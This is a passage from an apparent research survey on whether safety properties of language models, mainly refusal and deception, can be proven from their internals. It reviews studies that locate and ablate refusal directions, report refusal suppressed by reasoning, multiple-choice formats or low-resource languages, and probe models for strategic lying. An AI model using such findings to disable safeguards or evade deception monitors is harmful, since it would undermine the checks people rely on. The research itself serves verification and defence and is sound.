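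AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks line by line, which should help with some of these problems. If hand-written proofs were the bottleneck, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* argues, it may soon disappear. The team that studied the largest-number task devised 102 proof strategies, and an AI system could try far more. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because the proof checker would reject a faulty argument. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

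Even if the theorem is easy to prove, someone still has to run the program it describes on the model's weights, and the trade-off between operations and accuracy applies to that step. AI would have to find a program that is fast and also gives a tight bound. This is possible, because the suspicion about unexplained errors was that no short explanation exists *for people*, and an AI system can use arguments that nobody could follow. The 432-parameter network would be a good place to try, since its weights are public and ARC has specified how to score an answer.

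A better prover won't help if the weights contain no usable structure. The results of Adolfi and colleagues limit every algorithm, including any that an AI system invents. The ARC researcher adds a limit from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble a model this way, but a method that works for all possible weights would have to work on scrambled models too. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording each piece of structure as it forms during training.

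A prover also needs an exact statement to prove. Hazardous help and deception are harder to define than the largest of four numbers. The ARC researcher thinks the most neglected part of ARC's plan is the question of what to align a model to. An AI system could propose a definition, but a person would still have to decide whether it captures what matters, because a proof checker can't. A proof checker also can't verify numbers in a proof that come from measurements, such as BlockCert's block errors.

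## Why might a component have no fixed role?

A proof about one part of a network is most useful if that part does the same job on every input. Critics give three reasons to doubt that it does: the part may store many features at once, other parts may take over its job when someone removes the part, and its job may change with the context.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", often as a direction in activation space. If the activation at each position has 4,096 numbers, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. A network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

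In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. When each feature was rarely active, the networks learned to represent more features than they had dimensions, and often arranged the directions representing those features in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) explains why it matters that features are rarely active, using an example in which two features share a single number. One feature adds 1 to it and the other subtracts 1, so a ReLU can distinguish them by sign. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is active. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on 1 in 10,000 inputs.

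Such a rare error has little effect on the average performance a network is trained for, but a safety proof may have to account for it. Shi and colleagues also describe three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If all three are equally active, their sum is zero, so nothing that reads this layer can distinguish that state from one in which none is active. If one of the three meant "this request is hazardous", any check on the layer would miss it when all three were equally active.

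### Typical and worst-case interference

Large models have much more room for directions that barely overlap. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of vectors of length 1 along them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64.

Suppose 100 features are active, each with strength 1, and we take a reading to check whether another feature is active too. Each of the 100 changes that reading by about 1/64, up or down. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total is typically about √100/64, or 0.16, which is small compared with the reading of 1 that an active feature gives. If all the signs agree, the total is 100/64, or 1.56, which is large enough that an inactive feature could look active, or an active one inactive.

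The true worst case is even higher, because some pairs overlap by more than 1/64. If the layer stores a million features in random directions, someone able to choose which 100 to activate could produce interference of about 6.

Ordinary text probably produces a figure close to the typical one, but a proof must allow for the worst case, as it must with a circuit's unexplained errors.

Two theoretical results show how the difference grows with the number of active features, *k*. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied linear readouts, which multiply the activations by fixed weights. They proved that a readout that works for every combination of *k* features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as *k*². Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that growth in proportion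 to *k* is enough if the readout only has to work with high probability for a combination fixed in advance. Without noise, Vompa's condition on the number of dimensions, *d*, is

*d* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) · ln(2*m*/δ)

where *m* is the number of stored features, ε the largest acceptable error and δ the chance of failure. For a million features, an error of one half and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features. A simple proof for every combination multiplies *k* by the largest overlap between any two features. With a million random directions, that overlap is about 0.11, so the proof works for only 4 active features.

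Defenders can reply that the worst case may never occur. A prompt about knitting doesn't activate the features for tax law, Portuguese and organic chemistry. If few features are ever active together, or if the harmful combinations never arise, the bound could be much tighter.

This may well be true, but to prove it, someone would have to know what the features are, find a limit on how many of them any prompt can activate, and show that the limit holds for prompts written by an attacker. Vompa's result doesn't do this, because it assumes that the directions are random and that the combination was chosen without looking at them. An attacker with the weights could look for the prompt that activates the worst combination.

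Trained directions aren't random. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" may point in similar directions because they often occur together. This similarity makes ordinary text easier for a model to read, but the model may also have to understand unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July", which sample text covers worst.

### What interacting features add to a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* measures a related problem in trained models. Its proposed proof starts from a crosscoder's shared list of features, treats each MLP neuron as if only its strongest feature acted on it, and counts the effect of every other feature as error. If feature *i* is the strongest at a neuron, the error from another feature, *j*, is

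*I*(*i*, *j*) = *w* · |*p*ⱼ| / *N*

Here *p*ⱼ is how far feature *j* pushes the neuron's input up or down, *w* is the size of the neuron's output weights, and *N* adjusts for the size of the residual stream so that layers can be compared. The paper calls this the interaction metric.

For example, suppose the strongest feature pushes a neuron up by 3 and seven others push it by 1 each, some up and some down. The strongest feature's share of the total is 30%, which is the average share for a standard crosscoder on the 33-million-parameter story model. The other seven pushes may nearly cancel, but the metric ignores their signs and they count as 7 in the bound.

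The researchers also tried keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of a middle layer and deleting the rest. This preserved 10% of the performance that the full description preserved when they used a standard crosscoder, and 63% when they used one trained to avoid interactions.

That training raised the strongest feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, but raising it to 92% made the description 25% less accurate. The trade-off looked similar in a 124-million-parameter story model and across Pythia models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude. The amount of interaction therefore depends partly on how a crosscoder describes the model, which is encouraging because developers can choose a better description.

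But losing 37% of the performance is far too much for a safety proof, and a stronger penalty halved the accuracy of the full description in that layer. The metric also covers only MLP layers. The researchers have begun studying attention and the interactions they examined were sparse, but they don't have a complete formula for it.

In a small model that had learned to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger word, the trigger and part of the phrase showed much more interaction than ordinary text, even though the crosscoder's training data contained neither. If larger models behave the same way, strong interaction might serve as a warning, but the error bound would also be loosest on the inputs that matter most for safety.

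### What sparse dictionaries leave out

A crosscoder is one kind of sparse dictionary. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder, learns a long list of directions from a model's activations, so that adding up a few of them approximately reproduces any one activation. If these directions are to serve as components in a proof, the list should be complete, and a second training run should produce the same list.

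Researchers usually judge a dictionary's completeness by the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this score can be very misleading. In many models, a few huge activations cause most of the variation to lie along one direction, so a dictionary can score well by reproducing that direction and little else. Across the models they tested, dictionaries missed 12% to 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Those for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 missed 33% of it, even though they explained 99.96% of the total variation.

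The dominant direction also made the lists unstable. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. On average, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run. Each run used a different set of features to represent the dominant direction.

Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards fixed most of the instability in the top features. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then had a match, but across whole dictionaries only 44% to 68% did. The missing variation fell by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models tested. The instability of the top features was therefore largely an artifact of the method, but much of the missing variation remains unexplained.

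A feature can also fail to activate in some of the cases it seems to cover. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in which a feature for words that begin with S did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word also carried the information about its first letter. This happens because training rewards a dictionary for using fewer features at once, and it can happen even without superposition.

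If a feature for hazardous requests didn't activate on some of them, someone might correctly prove that the model refuses whenever the feature is active, but the proof wouldn't cover the requests the feature missed.

The part that a dictionary misses can also affect what the model does. Shi and colleagues review a 2025 study of an 18-layer model in which 39% of the traced influence from input to output passed through the dictionary's errors. Researchers can include these errors as extra terms to make their description match the model exactly on a given prompt. But to extend a proof to other prompts, they need a limit on the errors' effects there.

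### When other parts take over

Researchers often try to find out what a component does by removing it and seeing what changes. This is unreliable if other components compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair.

A well-known example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for copying the name, but researchers have documented eight others that copy it instead if those three are removed.

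*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how easy these backups are to find. Ranking heads by their importance in the intact model barely distinguished the eight backups from the rest, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94. An auditor who removed heads one at a time could easily conclude that the backups don't matter.

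If a component's role can change, a component-by-component guarantee faces two problems. A developer who removes the part that produces a harmful answer may find that another part now produces it. And a certificate that a part contributes almost nothing may be true of the intact model but stop being true once another part is changed.

The backups don't necessarily switch on in response to damage. In an experiment described in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers took a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The backups contributed more as the removals continued, while heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

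Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like the release of a brake. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the correct verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually instead of just removing it. They called its strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later unit was close to a straight line:

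*E*(λ) = *b* + γλ

Here *b* and γ are constants for that unit. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which always pushes against the core neurons' signal. For example, if *b* is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the normal model, opposing the correct verdict. Removing the signal changes the unit's contribution to +1, so it appears to compensate for the loss, although it has followed the same rule throughout. If the core neurons contribute 10, the total is 8 before the removal and 1 after it, so the ablation would underestimate their importance as 7.

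Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units and found reliable slopes in 68, of which 52 were counterweights. In Qwen2.5-7B, one counterweight's contribution went from −5.7 to +8.7 as they weakened and then reversed the signal. The fitted lines also predicted most of the variation at signal strengths not used to fit them. But they chose units whose weights were connected to words for truth or falsehood, and they tested only one simple task in the large models. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. It is too early to say whether self-repair works this way for refusal.

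Certification could account for redundancy by covering a group that contains a head and all its backups, instead of the head alone. It could also cover how each unit behaves over a range of conditions. The straight-line rule is a promising start because it describes a unit's behaviour both with and without the core signal. Redundancy could even make refusal easier to prove. If any one of several parts is enough to produce a refusal, a proof needs to show only that one of them always works and that the others can't cancel it.

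To certify a group, someone must first find all its members. The main heads and known backups in GPT-2 small total eleven, and the model has about 9 × 10^15 possible groups of that size, too many to test. The weights could help narrow the search. Ahmad and colleagues found that a later unit tended to respond more strongly if its input weights lined up with what the core neurons write. The correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model, so the weights are useful for making a shortlist, but it could easily miss a backup. The straight lines also come from measurements, so a proof would need a sound bound on how far a unit can depart from its line.

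### Refusal during and after reasoning

Even an intact component may do different things in different contexts. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their internal signs of refusal can change during that reasoning.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate how likely the model was to refuse. They applied it at each token position as several open reasoning models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters, worked through harmful requests. In models that often complied, the refusal score rose and stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the reasoning. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and the models then complied. Safer models showed little or no drop.

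Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a few attention heads that suppressed refusal. Removing 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful responses below 10%. But they warn that superposition makes it hard to change these heads without affecting other abilities, and that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve.

A certificate based on the middle of the reasoning would have been wrong about the answer. It is less certain that the models meant to refuse and then changed course, because the probe may partly detect harmful topics rather than upcoming refusals. Its examples of refusal came from harmful requests, while its other examples came from ordinary conversations.

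*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined recognizing harm and refusing separately in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. It used one probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and another to distinguish refusal from compliance when every request was harmful. The first worked throughout. The second worked when reasoning was switched off, but when reasoning was on, the signals for refusal and compliance overlapped within the reasoning text. The model may therefore recognize a harmful request all along without having settled on a refusal.

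They also compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response, as judged by another model.

| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| 8 | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| 30 | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| 32 | 7.6% | 23.1% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so a claim about the refusal of these models has to specify the mode.

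Further training can also change a component's role. When Yan and colleagues trained eight open models on multi-step maths problems, the rate of harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on a control dataset that only required copying had almost no effect on the rate, so the reasoning seems to matter more than the maths vocabulary. Neurons important for safety also changed more than comparable neurons. If the same neurons serve both reasoning and safety, refusal can't be separated from reasoning in those neurons, even if someone can localize it.

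### Refusal and the form of the answer

The form of the answer can matter as much as the reasoning. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared written-answer and multiple-choice versions of a standard test of hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the questions when asked for a written answer, but almost none when the questions were multiple-choice.

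In the written form, signs of refusal built up gradually over the layers. In the multiple-choice form, both models settled on an option in the middle layers and those signs never appeared. In Llama, the activations for questions it usually refused aligned with a direction associated with refusal about three times as strongly in the written form as in the multiple-choice form, where the alignment was close to that for harmless questions. The evidence from Qwen was similar but much weaker.

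Epifantsev and colleagues removed ten of Llama's attention heads that favoured answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the probability of a word that often begins a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing an option competes with refusing, but refusal recovered only slightly, so other parts are probably involved.

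These results show that a part supporting refusal in one format may be nearly inactive in another, so a developer who tested only one format could reach the wrong conclusion about that part. They don't show that the models would provide dangerous help, because a multiple-choice answer reveals much less than written instructions.

### Writing the context into the claim

A component guarantee already has conditions, so its defenders can add the context as another condition. The claim "this part causes refusal" could become "this part causes refusal when the reasoning is off and the answer is free text". An operator can enforce some of these conditions. For example, it could switch reasoning off for requests about dangerous chemicals, though this would make the answers somewhat worse.

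Other conditions are harder to enforce because they depend on text that a user or the model writes. With reasoning on, a proof would have to cover all the reasoning the model might produce, or at least all but a very unlikely share. Or the software could check the refusal score just before the answer and stop the model if the score had dropped, but the guarantee would then depend on the probe. Yin and colleagues' probe was wrong on just under 5% of its validation examples, and an attacker could look for prompts that fool it.

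The list of conditions could also become very long. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have about a million combinations, and a separate proof for each would be impractical unless most of them did not matter. Researchers discovered the effects of reasoning and answer format by testing models, and nobody has a way to list all the contexts that might matter. A proof that covers every input in a region doesn't need such a list, but so far these proofs have worked only for small regions or small networks.

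## Where in a model does refusal sit?

Researchers have looked for refusal in models' activations, in their weights and in the connections between their parts. Most of them change something inside an open model and count how often it still refuses. This can show that refusal is localized, but they also have to measure what else changed to show that it is separable.

### A single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Erasing the signal along that direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding to the signal made it refuse harmless ones. This is causal evidence, because changing the signal changed the behaviour. They also reported little effect on other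 abilities, which would make refusal separable as well as localized.

A single refusal direction would make verification much easier. Let *s* be the strength of the refusal signal along that direction at some middle layer. A verifier could prove that the earlier layers raise *s* above a threshold on every hazardous prompt, and that the later layers produce a refusal whenever *s* is above it. This is the assume-guarantee rule with an assumption about one number instead of thousands.

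*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) gives some support for this idea. It ranks about 261,000 connections between a model's components by their effect on the refusal signal at layer 15. The model normally refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts, but only 20.3% when the researchers disabled the top 3,000 connections. Disabling random sets of connections barely changed its tendency to refuse. With the top 3,000 still disabled, restoring only the normal strength of the signal at layer 15 recovered 94% of the lost tendency to refuse, measured at the end of the prompt.

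Just 699 connections, or 0.27% of the total, were enough to reconstruct 94% of the refusal signal. But the researchers had first erased the refusal direction in every layer and then measured how much of the signal these connections restored, so the result doesn't show that the connections could produce the signal from a prompt by themselves. The 94% is also an average over 64 prompts, whereas a proof needs a threshold that holds for every prompt. The paper states that it doesn't claim all refusal is one-dimensional.

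### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found many directions that control refusal in open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These directions form cones. A cone contains every direction made by adding a few basic directions in any proportions, without subtracting any. They found cones with up to five basic directions in every model they tested, but the larger cones contained more directions that affected refusal only weakly, especially in the smaller models.

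Wollschläger and colleagues also measured side effects. Removing the kind of direction that Arditi and colleagues used lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Removing directions optimized to avoid side effects lowered them by 2 to 4 points. Part of the apparent overlap between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from an imprecise choice of direction, but some of it remained, which makes it harder to guarantee refusal and honesty separately.

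Two directions at right angles can still affect each other across layers. Changing the activations along one leaves the amount along the other unchanged within that layer, but later layers compute nonlinear functions of the whole residual stream. As a result, when Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the signal along the other changed in later layers. They then searched for directions that don't influence each other in this way and found several. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing several of them together reduced refusal more than removing one, which suggests that they belong to different mechanisms.

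These mechanisms don't seem to be redundant in a way that would make refusal easier to prove. Suppressing just one of them made the same Gemma model comply with about a third of harmful requests. Some prompts can also weaken that direction without anyone editing the activations, so a proof about all prompts would have to account for them. Wollschläger and colleagues add that other regions they didn't find may also control refusal.

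### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model could fail to refuse because it doesn't recognize that a request is harmful, or because it recognizes the harm and complies anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction in models' activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while doing the same along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the request.

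Zhao and colleagues found that, on some jailbreak prompts, models internally represented the request as harmful but still didn't refuse. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar gap in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In some languages with little training data, these models represent the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

A guarantee of refusal therefore requires that the model recognize every hazardous request and that recognition always lead to refusal. Zhao and colleagues suggest avoiding the second requirement by having software read the harmfulness signal and stop the response if the signal is high. This worked at least as well as Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. The software check is easy to verify, but someone would still have to prove that the signal is high on every hazardous prompt.

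The second link may also take more than one pass through the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes an experiment on a multilingual model that, like Kimi K3, uses only some of its MLPs for each token. The researchers strengthened the harm signal at layer 10. This made a refusal token about five times more likely, measured at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. When they strengthened the signal again at every generated token, they recovered about 65% of refusal, and the effect was much stronger on malicious prompts than on benign ones. If refusal builds up over many tokens, a bound on a single pass can miss it. The drop in refusal at the end of long reasoning creates a similar problem.

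### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a user forgets to attach a file or asks what the model had for breakfast. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories include hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

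Joad and colleagues found a direction for each category and compared the directions by cosine similarity, the measure of overlap also used for features in superposition. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, typical similarities were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0. Random directions in a space that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the categories clearly have something in common. But the differences between them are too large to be explained by sampling error. When the researchers repeatedly estimated a single refusal direction from small random samples of prompts, the estimates had an average similarity of 0.96 to the direction from the full set.

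Despite these differences, amplifying any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2, each made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. One produced replies about being a machine, for example, while others produced moral objections or short expressions of confusion.

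Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control knob. The strength of the intervention probably exaggerates how similar the directions are, since any two will look alike if both make the model refuse almost everything. At a lower strength, Gemma 2 refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction.

Removing the safety direction caused safety refusals to collapse, but refusal rates in the categories unrelated to safety were still roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so those refusals must rely partly on something other than that direction.

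A second test in the same paper is harder to interpret. It used prompts that the models normally refused, drawn from all 11 categories. Removing the safety direction stopped only 2% to 14% of these refusals, depending on the model, even though about 65% of the prompts came from safety and content-policy categories. Removing a direction based on all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87%. This supports the idea of a shared core, but it also suggests that removing a direction found with one set of prompts can leave many refusals in place on another set.

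Joad and colleagues looked for the shared core with sparse dictionaries. Of the 16,384 features in each of Gemma 2's dictionaries, nearly 900 ranked among the 1,000 most associated with refusal in every category. A cutoff of 1,000 is generous, since amplifying only ten features per category was enough to cause refusals. Some of the shared features seemed to mean different things in different categories. An AI model labelling the features described one as marking requests that depend on missing material, but when it saw only prompts about crime, it described the same feature as marking requests for malicious software and for exposing people's private information. A certificate based on this feature as a detector of one kind of harm would be wrong in other contexts.

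### Moving refusal from one model to another

Experiments on activations show where a signal appears, but not which weights produce it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) investigated the weights by copying some of them from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used a 7-billion-parameter pair of models based on Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter pair based on Llama. For each pair, they took 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, choosing only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

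The table shows how many of the 30 prompts the second model refused after Zong and colleagues copied all the attention weights or all the MLP weights. They also copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, one block at a time, and the last column is the total number of refusals across those trials.

| Model pair and benchmark | All attention weights | All MLP weights | MLP blocks copied separately, added up |
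|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 25 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 47 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 1 |

The MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every case. On 100 new prompts for the Qwen pair, the MLP weights recovered 61 refusals and the attention weights recovered 8. MLPs contain most of the weights in models like these, which may explain part of the difference.

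Zong and colleagues also searched for the most important blocks by starting with the untrained model and repeatedly adding whichever block increased refusals most. The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which is striking across two model families. But its lead was small. For the Qwen pair, it produced 7 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, while the next-best blocks produced 6 and 9. On SGXSTest, it tied with other blocks for the Qwen pair, and for the Llama pair no block produced any refusals alone, so a tie-breaking rule chose it. In the Llama pair, it never produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. Refusal seems somewhat concentrated in these layers, but it also depends on others.

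Other methods locate refusal elsewhere. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer when the model lacks the knowledge. The two kinds of refusal share a direction, and the attention heads most closely tied to it were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen models, but spread from about 12% to 60% of the way through a Gemma model. These results suggest that a verifier can't assume the same location in every model. They may still be compatible with the results on layers 8 to 11, because some weights may detect a problem early and others turn it into a refusal later.

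In five of the six searches, adding another block from the safety-trained model reduced refusals at least once. For the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, refusals rose to 24 with six blocks and fell to 19 with all seven. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because in two of the five searches refusals dropped only once, by a single prompt, and in the 100-prompt test they fell only from 64 to 61 when the last block was added.

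The evidence that the parts interact is much stronger. For the Llama pair, Zong and colleagues chose 30 SGXSTest prompts that the safety-trained model refused. Copying only that model's MLP weights into the other model produced 4 refusals, and copying only its attention weights produced none. Most of the safety-trained model's refusals on this benchmark therefore depended on the MLP weights working together with other parts of the model.

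The MLP weights also transferred unwanted refusals. The Qwen model with the copied MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 when it had the copied attention weights. Dividing the model into MLP and attention weights didn't separate useful refusals from excessive ones.

### Weights that serve other purposes

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether safety is separable from general ability. They compared the weights of five open Llama and Qwen models, each with 1 to 7 billion parameters, before and after alignment training, and found the directions in which each model's weights had changed most. If safety were stored separately in the weights, it would probably be among these directions.

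They then trained the aligned models further, some on maths problems and some on harmful responses, and kept only the part of the new changes that lay along those directions. This preserved more of both the gain in maths and the increase in harmfulness than keeping a random part of the same size. When they trained on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the changes along those directions, both harmfulness and maths ability fell. The results were similar when they started from models trained specifically on safe responses. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect, whether good or bad.

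Ponkshe and colleagues also tested whether safety sits elsewhere in the weights. Alignment training and harmful training have opposite effects on safety, so both should change any region dedicated to it. But the changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from alignment training. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts also weren't consistently more similar to each other than to the activations from maths problems.

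This doesn't rule out a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that account for most of the change in the weights or most of the variation in the activations, and a direction can control refusal without accounting for much of either. The similarity between activations may also partly come from the few huge activations that Delisle and Tan found in many models. Still, the results are evidence against being able to mark off a region of the weights and certify it as the part responsible for safety.

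### Why the parts don't add up

Refusal in these models is localized, in that changing one signal can switch it off. But the weights behind that signal also serve other purposes, and no one has shown that refusal can be fully separated from them.

This is a problem for any composition step that adds up contributions. Suppose a verifier certified, for each MLP block in the Llama pair, how many of the 30 AdvBench prompts that block alone could make the model refuse. The certified counts would add up to 1, but all the blocks together produce 17 refusals. For the Qwen pair, the counts would add up to 47, which is more than the number of prompts, because different blocks can cause refusals of the same prompt. The sum is too low for one pair and too high for the other, so no fixed correction would work for both.

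The verifier could instead measure each block's effect in combination with the others. Eight blocks have 256 combinations, which is manageable, but 93 layers have about 10^28. The verifier could avoid testing them all by certifying only the combination that the finished model uses, but that amounts to verifying the whole model.

The assume-guarantee rule is a better option because it doesn't add anything up. The strength of the refusal signal is the best candidate so far for the condition that links the two halves of the model. The experiments suggest that the condition would also have to cover, among other things, the other refusal directions, the recognition of harm and every token the model generates. Nobody has yet written down such a condition for a language model and proved that either half satisfies its part.

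### Evidence from larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and larger models may represent different kinds of refusal more distinctly. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tested this in *Refusal Steering*, using Chinese models that refuse many questions about politics. In a model with 80 billion parameters, they reduced political refusals from 92% to 24%, while the model still refused 99% of harmful requests, the same as before. The same method also reduced political refusals in two 4-billion-parameter models, but their refusals of harmful requests fell too, from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues think the smaller models represent all refusals in similar ways, whereas the larger one can distinguish them.

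If separability does increase with size, frontier models could be easier to certify in this respect than the small models researchers usually study. But the 99% came from the best of eight configurations tried on the large model. With the other seven, the model still refused between 81% and 92% of harmful requests. The best configuration also reduced the model's score on engineering questions from 77% to 68%. The large model differs from the small ones in design as well as size.

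García-Ferrero and colleagues also note that their refusal direction spreads over many of the numbers in the residual stream, with the ten largest accounting for only 1.9% of its total magnitude. A single direction can involve every number in the vector, so they are wrong to treat this spread as evidence that refusal isn't concentrated in one direction. The spread does mean that a verifier couldn't isolate refusal by watching a handful of those numbers.

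The main public evidence on commercial models comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight production model at the time, which is of undisclosed size. It used circuit tracing, which describes a model's activations as features and graphs how those features influence one another and the next token. In the graph for a refusal, features for a dangerous subject fed into features for harmful requests and refusals, which made the first word of the refusal more likely. This broadly agrees with the separation between recognizing harm and refusing in open models.

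Each graph explains one token of one response, so even a complete graph would not establish a claim about all hazardous prompts. The graphs are also incomplete. Anthropic says the method reveals part of what happens inside the model, in case studies of ten kinds of behaviour. A proof would have to bound the influence of everything the graph leaves out, including anything its list of features misses.

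Claude 3.5 Haiku is also much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The largest open model in these studies has 80 billion parameters, about one thirty-fifth as many as Kimi K3. Researchers with enough computing power could repeat the experiments on Kimi K3 because its weights are public. Only the developers of closed frontier models, and those they give access to, can do so on those models.

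## Where in a model does deception sit?

The text of a response often doesn't show whether it is a lie, so many researchers look for signs of lying in the model's activations instead.

They start by collecting responses that they can label as honest or deceptive, and record the activations for each. They then train a probe to tell the two groups apart and test it on situations that weren't in the training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a 2026 paper on detecting deception, describes the standard version, a linear probe:

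*P*(deceptive) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each number in the activation vector *h* by a learned weight from *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability with the function σ. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In 2025 the evaluation group Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives their scores on new cases of strategic deception as 0.96 to 0.999. In one test, the model plays a trader who acts on an inside tip and then has to report to a manager. But Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, note that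 Apollo's researchers didn't consider the probes robust enough to be the only defence.

### Do all lies look alike?

Honesty would be much easier to guarantee if every lie left the same mark. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) looked for such a mark in three families of open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Nyoma elicited lies by telling the models that a certain fact was false in a story and that they should stay in character, and elicited honest answers by asking the plain question.

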